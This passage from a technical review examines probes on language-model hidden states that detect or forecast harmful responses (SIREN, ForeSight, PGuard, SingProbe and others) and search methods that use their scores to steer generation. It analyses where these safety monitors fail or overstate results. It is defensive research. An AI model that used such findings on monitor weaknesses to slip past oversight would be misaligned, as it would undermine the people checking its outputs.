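Jiao and colleagues built a detector, SIREN, that uses only the most useful hidden-state values from every layer. They average the hidden states over all tokens of a text and fit a linear probe to each layer. They train the probes with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and drives many weights to zero or close to it. They then rank the individual hidden-state values by the size of their weights and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, typically 60% to 90%. They call these values "safety neurons".

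On Llama 3.2 1B, the 60% setting kept 571 of 32,706 numbers and reached an average F1 of 84.0, compared with 85.7 for all of them. Under 2% of the numbers therefore hold most of the useful information. The name "safety neurons" overstates what the method shows, though, because a large weight shows that a number helps to classify text, not that it causes the model to write safe or harmful responses.

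SIREN next multiplies the selected numbers from each layer by

(f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min),

where f is the F1 of that layer's own probe, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest F1 of any layer. The best layer gets a factor of 1 and the worst a factor of 0. A small neural network classifies the combined list. On Qwen3 4B, the best single layers, near the middle of the model, reached an F1 of about 79, while SIREN reached 86.7. Since SIREN adds both more layers and a non-linear network, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

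### Applying a whole-response classifier to prefixes

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN only on complete texts. To score a prefix, they averaged the hidden states up to the latest token and left everything else unchanged. They tested this on reasoning texts in which human annotators had marked the harmful passage. SIREN caught more of these texts than Qwen3Guard-Stream did, both at the end of the marked passage and up to 256 tokens later.

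The test contained only harmful texts, so it could not measure false alarms on safe prefixes. It also measured detection after the harm had appeared, which is easier than predicting it.

Averaging over the whole prefix lets a long harmless opening dilute later harm. With a linear probe and the logits from the smoothing example (−2 for harmless tokens and 6 for harmful ones), it takes 67 harmful tokens after 200 harmless ones to push the average above zero, compared with five for a 16-token window. Very short prefixes are also a problem, because an average over five tokens fluctuates far more than the averages over complete texts that the classifier was trained on.

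SIREN scored prefixes better with the hidden states of Qwen3 0.6B than with those of Qwen3 4B, although the larger model gave better results on complete texts. Accuracy on finished responses is evidently a poor guide to which probe will work best on unfinished ones. Jiao and colleagues suggest that features of whole texts may transfer better to prefixes in small models, but they leave the question open.

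### When a more complex probe pays

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network with at least one non-linear step. Unlike a linear probe, it can respond to combinations, such as a dangerous topic together with step-by-step instructions. Other probes also use earlier tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, with weights that depend on their hidden states. A recurrent probe keeps a short list of numbers and updates it at each token.

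Simple linear probes can compete with separate classifiers. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, their probe on all layers missed fewer attacks than a classifier built from a small language model, and nearly matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. An earlier paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, reported that linear probes did about as well as a classifier 2% of the main model's size. The main model's final layer, retrained as a detector, beat classifiers a quarter of the model's size. More capacity can help, but a retrained layer needs far more computation than a linear probe.

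These comparisons don't include small non-linear probes. Alfano and colleagues compared six of them, but without a plain linear probe as a baseline. The table gives the partial AUROC for individual passages and whole conversations, with standard errors of 0.005 to 0.008.

| Probe | Passages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (minGRU, used in the Iris Cyber Probe) | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Recurrent (Mamba-2) | 0.878 | 0.947 |
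| Attention to recent tokens plus recurrent memory | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| Attention to all earlier tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| MLP on each token separately | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention with fixed queries | 0.786 | 0.930 |

The recurrent probes were clearly better than the MLP at finding harmful passages, but only slightly better at judging whole conversations. Using earlier tokens does not guarantee better results, since attention with fixed queries, which looks for the same patterns at every position, did worst. Kramár and colleagues found that similar attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. They got better results by taking the highest value over tokens, or over short windows, instead of averaging over the whole text.

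The recurrent probe's advantage also depended on the amount of data. It performed about as well as the MLP with 10,000 labelled passages, but it gained more from additional data and was still improving at about a million passages. It also used less computation, at roughly 0.7 million operations per token against 1.3 million for the MLP, because the best MLP needed a wider layer.

The accuracy of non-linear probes also varies with their random initial weights. Kramár and colleagues used this variation by training many copies and keeping the one that did best on validation data.

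Extra capacity is most likely to help when conversations are long, labels are plentiful and precise, and the probe has to locate the harm. For responses of a few hundred tokens with one label each, a linear probe on several layers, trained with smoothing and weighted losses, is a sensible starting point. A recurrent probe would still be practical in a search. Each branch needs its own copy of the probe's memory, but that memory can be small, as in the Iris Cyber Probe, where it is 128 numbers.

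## How early and how accurately can a probe foresee harm?

Probes can predict better than chance, from the first token of a response, whether the finished response will be harmful. This helps a search only if the probe can distinguish between branches of the same prompt, and much of the early signal may come from the prompt itself, which all branches share. Some published results also measure how quickly a probe detects harm that has already appeared, which is easier than predicting it.

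### The first few tokens

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hidden states at the first token of a response already predict whether the full response will be harmful. The token itself reveals little, since "I" or "The" can open almost any response. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B answered prompts from five safety collections. Three other language models judged each finished response, and the study kept only those with unanimous verdicts. This removed about a quarter of Llama's responses, presumably the hardest to classify.

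The detector, also called ForeSight, keeps the most useful numbers from each of several layers, as SIREN does. It then averages those that tend to rise and fall together, and a small neural network turns the averages into a score.

ForeSight reached an average macro F1 of 73.1 on Llama's responses and 76.7 on Qwen's. On the HarmEval collection, it classified 79.1% of Llama's responses correctly, compared with 75.6% for the best ready-made judge, which could read the first ten tokens, and 60.5% for RoBERTa, a small text classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on those ten tokens. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 86 responses, so ForeSight's lead over the best judge would be three responses.

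The largest reported gain is based on even fewer cases. Qwen3 8B refused most HarmEval prompts, and the judges unanimously called only 9 of its 550 responses harmful. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 93 safe responses and one harmful response, which gives the following counts.

| Detector | Caught the harmful response | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
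| ForeSight | yes | 1 | 98.9% | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | yes | 9 | 90.4% | 56.6 |
| RoBERTa | no | 0 | 98.9% | 49.7 |

ForeSight's lead of 26.5 points over Llama Guard 3 therefore comes from eight fewer false alarms. If ForeSight had missed the one harmful response, its score would have fallen below 50. The results across all five collections and both models are more convincing, because ForeSight had the best F1 in nine of the ten combinations.

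*AERIC* describes a probe that predicts whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens. Two more linear scores adjust this forecast. One lowers the combined score when the response looks supportive or cautious. The other raises it when the hidden state has moved away from the prompt's in a direction typical of unsafe replies. Training found this direction by comparing safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts, 981 in all.

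The probe's best-known results use the score at the end of a completed response, so they do not measure how well it foresees harm. On DiaSafety, a set of dialogues in which harm depends on context, the probe's AUROC was 0.71, against 0.68 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On Harmful Advice, the figures were 0.86 and 0.82. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on both datasets. Without the two corrections, the 16-token forecast reached 0.68 on DiaSafety and 0.69 on Harmful Advice, so the corrections accounted for nearly half of the probe's improvement over chance on Harmful Advice.

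A second test in *AERIC* measured how often the probe flagged replies within their early tokens. The threshold was set to flag at most 10% of safe replies in a calibration set. Qwen3 8B answered 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, and the probe flagged 57.5% of the replies within 8 tokens and 64.4% within 64. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.7% and 10.6% of the same replies within those limits.

The gap could mean that the probe predicted harm before the other detector could detect it. It could also mean that the probe reacted to the harmful requests, especially since nearly nine in ten of its flags came within the first eight tokens. The test setup discouraged refusals, so many replies may well have become harmful. But the paper reports no harm labels for them, so we can't tell which flags were correct.

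### Early flags and early harm

*PGuard* (2026), which presents a family of probes from Alibaba, tested early detection by replaying unsafe responses token by token and recording when the probe's score first crossed the threshold. Of the responses the probe detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. In a 500-token response, the first 10% is 50 tokens, or two to three sentences.

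These percentages leave out the unsafe responses that the probe missed. If it detects 80% of all unsafe responses, it flags only 69% of all unsafe responses within the first tenth of their length. A detector that flagged every response at its first token would score 100%, so these percentages are informative only alongside a false alarm rate. PGuard's false alarm rate is reasonably low. The versions that use earlier tokens flagged about 4% to 5% of responses to harmless prompts, both in real chats and in tests full of alarming words.

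The larger problem is that the harm usually begins early. The *SingProbe Technical Report* notes that most unsafe responses in existing collections turn harmful near the start, and the first sentence was unsafe in 91% of the responses in StreamGuard's main test. A flag within the first tenth of a response may therefore come after the harm. To measure foresight, a test has to compare when the flag comes with when the harm begins.

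Ant Group's SingStreamBench benchmark marks where harm begins in a response. Its core set has 210 manually checked examples, including some with long safe openings before the harm and some with refusals of harmful requests. SingProbe reached a token AUROC of 0.96 on it, against 0.87 to 0.89 for versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream. But the benchmark counts every token before the harm as safe, so a probe that correctly raised its score in advance would score worse. This makes it suitable for testing how promptly a probe detects harm once it appears, but unsuitable for choosing a probe for a search that needs forecasts.

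### While a model is still reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a probe more time. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful prompts to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from there, and used an automatic judge to label each answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, and tested it on prompts left out of training.

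The table shows F1 for one 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned for up to 500 tokens. Because most answers were unsafe, Chan and colleagues computed F1 for the safe ones.

| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the reasoning text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, given only instructions | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
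| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

On a smaller set of 60 examples, the probe, trained on only 100 examples, also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of seven graduate students. The students who had studied those training examples did worse than the ones who had not. Several had picked up on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning. The text can mislead more careful readers too, because a model may write that a request is illegal and then fulfil it anyway.

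The probe's advantage was less clear for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It still had the best F1, but F1 depends on the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve measures ranking across all thresholds, so it matters more for a search that ranks branches. On this measure, one text classifier scored 61.1 and the probe 54.2 for the first model, and the two were practically level for the second.

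Chan and colleagues took a probe trained on finished reasoning and applied it at earlier points. F1 rose almost linearly, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. They concluded that reliable prediction takes about half of the reasoning. They also trained separate probes to predict the answer that the model would give 50 sentences later. These reached an F1 of only 35 to 40 after at most five sentences, and 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences. The probe trained on finished reasoning did better at this task without being trained to look ahead, probably because the outcome often settles early.

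Newer models seem to settle on refusing or complying even earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would refuse the request or comply with it. For four models with up to 20 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%.

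These results are hard to compare with the F1 of 50 that Chan and colleagues found at the start of the reasoning, although they look much better. Ri and colleagues used different models and a different measure, and they trained their probes at the same position where they tested them.

They also checked directly how much the rest of the reasoning matters. For each prompt, they sampled eight lines of reasoning, cut each one off after 20% of its length, and sampled eight answers from every cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

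4q(1 − q)

measures how open the outcome still is. It equals 1 when half the answers refuse, and 0 when all of them refuse or none do. The average was below 0.2 in all four models, which is about what a 95-to-5 split gives. If a search on such a model branches only in the later reasoning, most of its branches will end the same way, and even a perfect probe could not improve the outcome much.

### Forecasts from text that is still safe

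SingProbe's rollout test, described earlier, comes closest to measuring foresight. The forecast was the probe's score at the last token of each of the 500 safe openings. A separate safety model, YuFeng-XGuard, judged the eight continuations of each opening.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* reports an unsafe share of 12% overall and about 2% in the group with the lowest probe scores. Across the five highest-scoring groups, the share rose from 8% to 14%, 16%, 20% and 43%. None of the openings contained harm, so the scores cannot have reflected harm already in the text.

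The forecast is useful but rough. In the highest-scoring group, 57% of the continuations were safe, so a search that dropped all of these openings would lose more safe responses than harmful ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many alternatives the search has. The trend also doesn't show that the probe's scores depended on the openings at all, because the high-scoring openings may have followed more dangerous prompts.

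### When the prompt gives the answer away

A probe can score well on an ordinary test just by recognising harmful prompts. The probe in the earlier example had an AUROC of 0.95 but could not distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal to the same prompt, so it would be useless for choosing between branches.

There is good evidence that real probes rely partly on the prompt. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions from the start of the prompt to its end. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply just before the model began to write. Much of what a probe reads at the first generated token is therefore already present at the end of the prompt.

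Chan and colleagues' probe also achieved a little under half of its eventual gain over guessing from the prompt alone. Its F1 was about 50 before any reasoning, compared with about 27 for guessing. Wang and colleagues found that ForeSight wrongly flagged some safe or evasive replies to alarming prompts.

None of this makes the early signal worthless. An operator who wants to know which conversations need a closer look can use a probe that recognises dangerous prompts. A search that has already chosen its prompt needs to know what the response adds, and three controls can measure that:

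- A prompt-only probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and trains on the same outcome labels. If it predicts as well as the probe on the response, the response has added nothing.
- A text classifier trains on the same labels and reads the same prompt and partial response. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden states contain no more usable information than the words.
- AUROC within each prompt compares harmful and safe responses only when they come from the same prompt, and then averages over prompts. It needs several responses per prompt and leaves out prompts whose responses all end the same way.

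The next table shows which controls appear in the main results of each paper.

| Study | Prompt-only probe | Trained text classifier | AUROC within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | partly | partly | no |
| *AERIC* | no | no | no |
| *PGuard* | no | no | no |
| Chan and colleagues | partly | yes | no |
| Ri and colleagues | yes | partly | no |
| *SingProbe Technical Report* | no | no | no |

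Wang and colleagues found that their first-token classifier was less accurate when applied to the hidden state before the first token, and took this as evidence that the first token adds information. But a classifier trained at one position can fail at another just because the hidden states are distributed differently, so the comparison needs a probe trained on the prompt state. Chan and colleagues' measurement before any reasoning has the same problem, and may understate how well a probe can predict harm from the prompt alone.

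The RoBERTa text classifier in the ForeSight study received the first ten response tokens but not the prompt. ForeSight's hidden states carry information about both, so its advantage over RoBERTa may come from the prompt. Ri and colleagues' text classifier received only the first token of the reasoning and did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. The first word is therefore not the source of the signal, but a classifier that received the whole prompt might have done far better. Only Chan and colleagues trained a text classifier on both the prompt and the reasoning, and it did clearly worse than their probe in most comparisons.

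Two small experiments come closer to testing a choice between branches. Wang and colleagues took 25 prompts to which Llama had responded harmfully and resampled the first token until ForeSight gave a low score. They found a low-scoring token for 21 prompts, and 17 of the 21 new responses were safe. They did not compare these results with responses from first tokens drawn at random. If a new response to these prompts were safe half the time, about 12 of the 25 would have been safe without the probe.

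The other experiment, in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, grew 24 branches from each of 16 safe openings and dropped the highest-scoring ones. The remaining branches led to fewer unsafe continuations than a random selection did. This is the best available sign that a probe can rank branches. But the published result pools all 384 branches, so some of the gain may come from dropping more branches from riskier prompts.

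### Text the model writes itself

Most of these tests have the model read responses from a dataset, which it may not have written. In a search, the model writes every branch itself. To measure the difference, Ant Group had two versions of Ling-3.0 write their own responses to prompts from HarmBench, WildGuard and XSTest. SingProbe's average F1 fell from 0.83 on the datasets' responses to 0.47 on the model's own for the smaller version, and from 0.86 to 0.65 for the larger.

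Nobody had labelled the new responses, so the test used four detectors and compared each one with the majority vote of the other three.

| Detector | Smaller model: accuracy | Smaller model: F1 | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 81% | 0.47 | 96% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 0.52 | 97% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 88% | 0.52 | 97% | 0.52 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 88% | 0.58 | 96% | 0.60 |

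All four detectors have a low F1, which suggests that the test itself explains much of the drop. The *SingProbe Technical Report* attributes the drop to the rarity of harmful responses. On XSTest with the larger model, for example, SingProbe agreed with the vote on 98.7% of responses but had an F1 of only 0.54. That F1 means that for every 10 responses both labeled unsafe, there were about 17 on which they disagreed. With so few unsafe responses, changing a handful of verdicts would change the F1 a lot.

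Imperfect reference labels make this worse. Suppose 30 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the majority vote misses three of them and wrongly flags 10 safe ones. A perfect detector would match the vote on 27 harmful responses and differ from it on 13 others, for an F1 of 0.81. If half of the responses were harmful and the vote's error rates stayed the same, the same detector would score 0.94.

Detectors can also share mistakes. If several miss the same subtle kind of harm, the vote will repeat their error, and their agreement will look like accuracy. The scores in the table are also not strictly comparable, because each detector is graded against a different set of labels. SingProbe's own verdict counts in the vote that grades its competitors.

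Rarity and noisy labels do not explain everything. With the smaller model, SingProbe disagreed with the vote on 19% of responses, while the others disagreed on 12% to 13% under nearly the same conditions. This suggests that the probe is weak on that model or that its threshold is badly placed.

SingProbe's hallucination scores also suggest that probes are less accurate on freely written text than on replayed text. Their AUROC was 0.78 and 0.80 on replayed text but 0.68 and 0.73 on freely written text, using labels from a language model that compared each answer with a known correct one. AUROC doesn't fall just because errors are rare, but the two tests used different questions, so harder material may explain some of the difference. Even so, anyone using a probe in search should expect lower accuracy than on benchmarks with replayed responses, and should test the probe on branches written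 by the model they are searching with.

### When the last token misleads

A simple linear probe scores a branch from the hidden state of the newest token. That state can include information from all the earlier text, but the model computes it mainly to predict the next token. The state at a comma or a word such as "the" may therefore represent the harmfulness of the whole passage less clearly than the state a few tokens earlier.

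A search makes this problem worse if it stops every branch after a fixed number of tokens, because the last token is arbitrary. Suppose the last three logits are 2, 2 and −1 in one branch and 0, 0.2 and 0.1 in another. The second branch looks more dangerous if we score only the last token. If we average the three logits, the scores are 1.0 and 0.1, and the first branch looks more dangerous.

*PGuard* compares probes that read only the current token with two kinds that also use earlier tokens. One combines running averages over several lengths of text, and the other is recurrent. The table shows average F1 on eight collections of responses.

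| Probe | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Running averages | 0.858 | 0.833 |
| Recurrent | 0.845 | 0.860 |

The single-token probes also gave less stable scores. Among the responses they flagged in one collection, only 60% to 69% had 50 consecutive tokens scoring above 0.5, compared with about 93% when running averages were used. Averaging itself explains part of this difference, because it smooths any sequence, including a wrong one. The higher F1 is better evidence that earlier tokens add information.

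Memory does not always help. On prompts about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological and similar weapons, the single-token probe for Qwen3.5 9B had the best average F1, at 0.833, compared with 0.789 and 0.773 for the other two probes. In these tests the probe read the whole prompt, and Ri and colleagues found the strongest signal at the prompt's end. A search cannot rely on partial generations stopping where the signal is that strong.

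How much a probe gains from averaging also depends on the task. The *AERIC* probe blends each new score into a running average. Raising the weight of the newest token from 10% to 70% lowered its AUROC only from 0.720 to 0.710 on DiaSafety, and hardly at all on Harmful Advice. These results are for completed responses, where the final token usually ends a sentence, so they may understate the loss for branches cut off mid-sentence.

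A probe can also fail when it is applied at a different token position from the one it was trained on. When Wang and colleagues applied their first-token classifier to later tokens, it stayed fairly accurate on Llama but became less accurate on Qwen3 8B. If a search scores branches after 30, 60 and 90 tokens, its probe should therefore be trained and tested at those positions, and branches should be compared at the same length or at the end of a sentence.

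## How do the scores decide which branches a search follows?

A search can use the scores to order branches in a queue, keep the best few, drop the worst, or choose among candidate tokens at every step. The method affects how safe the final response is and how much text the model generates.

### Four rules on one small tree

Suppose the model writes four 30-token openings in response to the same prompt. Each opening can continue in two equally likely ways for another 30 tokens. The search then picks one branch, and the model finishes it by ordinary sampling. Suppose also that every score equals the exact future risk, so the probe's mistakes don't affect the example.

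| Opening | Score after 30 tokens | Scores after 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | A1: 0.12, A2: 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | B1: 0.02, B2: 0.58 |
| C | 0.45 | C1: 0.35, C2: 0.55 |
| D | 0.85 | D1: 0.75, D2: 0.95 |

If the four openings are equally likely, 45% of responses are harmful without a search. The safest branch, B1, comes after the second-safest opening.

The simplest rule drops the worst branches and draws at random from the rest. Dropping C and D lowers the risk to 0.25. The model writes five blocks of 30 tokens, four for the openings and one for the continuation.

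At each step, beam search extends every branch it has kept, then keeps a fixed number of the best results. A beam of width 1 keeps only A and ends with A1, at a risk of 0.12. A beam of width 2 also keeps B and finds B1. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) describes a beam search for reasoning problems that ranks branches with a classifier on the hidden state of the newest token.

A wider beam does not always help. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs examples in which a beam discards the best branch unless its width grows exponentially with the length of the text. This happens even with exact scores, because each score is an average over a branch's continuations. Many fairly good branches can therefore fill the beam and push out one that has a worse average but contains the best ending.

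Best-first search avoids discarding branches. It keeps all open branches in a queue and always extends the one with the best score, as *LLM-First Search* (2025) describes. In the example it extends A first. If the search accepts any risk below 0.15, it stops at A1. If it requires a risk below 0.05, it returns to B, the next in the queue, and finds B1. A beam of width 1 could not do this because it has already discarded B. (A search that measures risk can use the same queue in reverse order.)

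*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) describes a related method, A*, which adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. Future risk doesn't need this addition, because the judge scores the whole response and the risk therefore already includes any harm written so far.

Finally, a score can choose among candidate tokens. If A, B, C and D were single tokens, always taking the lowest score would be the same as a beam search of width 1 with one-token blocks. Such a search usually considers only the model's few most likely tokens. If those are C and D, the lowest score it can reach is 0.45. A gentler version, such as Einbinder and colleagues' filter, removes only the riskiest tokens and lets the model sample from the rest.

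| Rule | Blocks written | Branch chosen | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2 | random | 0.45 |
| Drop the worst half, draw from the rest | 5 | from A or B | 0.25 |
| Beam of width 1 | 6 | A1 | 0.12 |
| Queue, stopping below 0.15 | 6 | A1 | 0.12 |
| Beam of width 2 | 8 | B1 | 0.02 |
| Queue, stopping below 0.05 | 8 | B1 | 0.02 |
| Write every branch, score only at 60 tokens | 12 | B1 | 0.02 |

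### How often to score

The last row of the table shows that with early scoring, a beam of width 2 finds the same branch with a third less text, because the scores at 30 tokens rule out C and D. But early scoring also makes the narrower beam lose B1. Frequent scoring saves text but bases each decision on less evidence about where a branch is going.

Frequent scoring with a separate judge also takes a lot of computation. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 to score Llama 3 8B's responses to harmful prompts. With about 90 trillion operations available, about 50% of the chosen responses were harmful when the judge scored only complete responses, compared with about 70% for beam search and 80% for a more elaborate tree search, because both searches used much of the available computation on the judge. Doubling the number of branches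 per step from two to four reduced the beam search's harmful share from 78% to 56%, but increased the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. The exact percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 prompts, so it is uncertain which of the two tree methods performed better.

Qiu and colleagues trained a judge that scores every possible next token in a single call. A probe also avoids most of the computation needed for judging, but only for text the model has already processed. To compare ten candidates by their hidden states, the search has to run the model on all ten and then discard nine of the results.

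Scoring short blocks instead of single tokens reduces this waste. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) reports that choosing among blocks of two or four tokens worked at least as well as choosing single tokens in dialogue and summarisation. Choosing single tokens took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as choosing blocks of four.

Much longer blocks can work even better when responses are long. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on competition mathematics, and 4,096 worked best. The guided responses averaged about 11,000 tokens, so the search made only about three choices per response.

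A search for safe outputs probably needs to make its choices earlier. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, compared ways to divide a fixed number of candidate blocks among the steps of a search. For example, 12 blocks allow three candidates at each of four steps, or six at the first step and then three, two and one. Schedules that tried more candidates at the start did better than even ones, and schedules that tried more at the end did worst.

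On HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, GPT-4.1 preferred the responses from the front-loaded search to ordinary ones 87% of the time, averaged over eight models. Picking the best of 30 complete responses instead gave 79%. These figures measure preference rather than how often the responses were harmful, and the search used scores from a separate reward model instead of a probe. Still, the result agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that whether a model refuses or complies is mostly settled early.

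Any such comparison needs a control, because a search that generates more text might improve the result even if its scores are useless. Wang, Zhou and colleagues replaced their model's choices of blocks with random ones and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell, so the scores were helping.

### SingProbe's pruning test

The pruning test in the *SingProbe Technical Report* is the most direct check of whether a probe can pick out dangerous branches. Ling-3.0-flash wrote 24 different 64-token continuations for each of 16 safe prefixes, for 384 branches in total. The team recorded SingProbe's score at the end of each branch, then sampled eight rollouts from that point. YuFeng-XGuard judged all 3,072 rollouts.

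Ant Group then calculated what would have happened if a search had dropped the branches with the highest probe scores. It compared this with dropping branches at random and with the ideal choice, dropping the branches that had the most harmful rollouts. The table shows the share of the remaining rollouts that were harmful.

| Branches dropped | Random | SingProbe | Ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
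| None | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.22 | close to 0 |

The probe clearly did better than chance, but even after nine in ten branches were dropped, more than a fifth of the remaining rollouts were harmful.

Matching the ideal ranking at 50% shows that the probe can recognise branches that are almost always harmful, but it is little evidence that the probe can make finer distinctions. If the average is 0.76 over all branches and 0.53 over the half that the search kept, it must be about 0.99 over the half that it dropped. At least half of the branches were therefore harmful almost every time. To match the ideal ranking, the probe only had to fill the dropped half with such branches, in any order.

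The results at 90% give some evidence that the probe's scores still helped distinguish harmful branches from harmless ones in the safer half. The branches that the search dropped between 50% and 90% had a harmful share of about 0.61, compared with 0.22 for the last tenth. The ideal ranking did much better in this half.

Part of the ideal ranking's lead is luck, because Ant Group ranked the branches using the same rollouts it used to evaluate the ranking. If every branch had a true risk of 0.5 and eight rollouts, some would have few harmful results by chance. Keeping the 10% with the fewest would give a measured harmful share of about 0.20, even though those branches would be no safer than the others. SingProbe's results don't have this problem, because the team recorded its scores before sampling the rollouts.

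The choice of prefixes also made a large effect more likely. Ant Group selected prefixes for which three to five of eight earlier rollouts were harmful, so that each could lead to both safe and harmful responses. On ordinary prefixes, most branches may end the same way, in which case dropping some would change little.

The harmful share was between 38% and 63% for every prefix in the earlier rollouts but 76% across the new branches, and this difference is unexplained. Ordinary sampling should leave the average risk unchanged. The share may have risen because the 24 continuations had to be different from each other. If the safe ones often began with the same refusal, removing duplicates would discard more safe branches than harmful ones, and the 76% would overstate how often the model produces harm from these prefixes.

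The most important limitation for search is that the results pool all 384 branches from the 16 prefixes. Suppose that every branch from eight of the prefixes had a risk of 0.99 and every branch from the other eight had a risk of 0.53. A probe that recognised only the dangerous prefixes could drop all 192 of their branches and reproduce the result for dropping 50%, even if it could not distinguish two branches of the same prefix. When 90% are dropped, the 38 remaining branches could all come from two prefixes.

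A better test would compare rollouts from the lowest-scoring of each prefix's 24 branches with rollouts from a randomly chosen branch of the same prefix. Ant Group could make this comparison with the data it already has. The current result supports using SingProbe to drop the most dangerous branches, but it doesn't show how much safer that would make the response to a given prompt.

### InferenceGuard and "almost surely" safe responses

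*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a full search instead of one simulated afterwards. Its system, InferenceGuard, uses beam search and tracks the harm in each branch as the search proceeds.

A separate cost model reads the response as it grows and assigns safety costs to it. Each branch starts with a budget of 10, and a tracker z records how much is left:

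z(next) = (z − cost) / γ.

The constant γ, set to 0.999, makes early costs count slightly more than later ones. Without γ, costs of 2, 3 and 6 would reduce the budget z from 10 to 8, then 5, then −1. Once z reaches zero or less, the branch receives a large penalty that ranks it behind every branch with budget left.

InferenceGuard looks ahead using a critic, a neural network that reads the language model's hidden states, its stored attention data and the value of z. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, far more than a linear probe. Its two outputs estimate the probability that the branch will finish within its budget and how helpful the finished response will be. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five responses per prompt, generated by the language model itself, and labelled every prefix with the outcome of its full response. Because the responses came from the same model, the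 critic should learn to predict the future risk as measured by the cost model.

In the main experiments, the search generated 128 continuations of 32 tokens at each step and kept the best 32. If the critic gives a branch more than a 50% chance of staying within budget, the search ranks it by predicted helpfulness. Otherwise the branch receives the penalty. In the small tree, D would fail this test but C, with a risk of 0.45, would pass, and would rank first if it had the highest predicted helpfulness. The search could still reject C at a later step.

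If no branch passes, the search runs a second time and forbids the tokens that the failed branches used at the same positions.

"Almost surely safe" is a mathematical term meaning safe with probability 1. The proof uses an idealised version of the problem in which exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty. Any method of choosing tokens with a finite expected penalty must have zero probability of exceeding the budget, because even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty makes the average infinite. The best such method is therefore safe with probability 1.

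This argument is valid, but it assumes that a method with finite cost exists for the prompt and that the search finds the best one. The actual search uses a limited number of branches, an imperfect critic and a finite penalty, so the guarantee does not cover it. "Safe" here means only that the total cost stays within the budget, so the result is no better than the cost model.

The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, so a branch's remaining budget can never increase. Ji and colleagues call this assumption natural, but most of the average costs they report are below zero. If a cost model can give negative values, later harmless text can offset an earlier harmful passage.

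InferenceGuard was tested on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, using Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B, which does. The table compares it with a beam search that also tracks the budget, both using 128 branches. Reward is another model's rating of helpfulness.

| | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: time | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward | Beaver: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
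| No search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 s | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 s |
| Beam search with budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 s | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 s | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 s | 100% | 10.27 | 39 s |

On Alpaca, the search tripled the share of safe responses, but it took about 65 times as long as ordinary generation and still exceeded the budget on 9% of prompts. The critic, which uses the hidden states, added about three percentage points on Alpaca and 0.3 on Beaver, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. Even without the critic, InferenceGuard did far better than plain beam search on Alpaca, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the plain search not taking its earlier mistakes into account.

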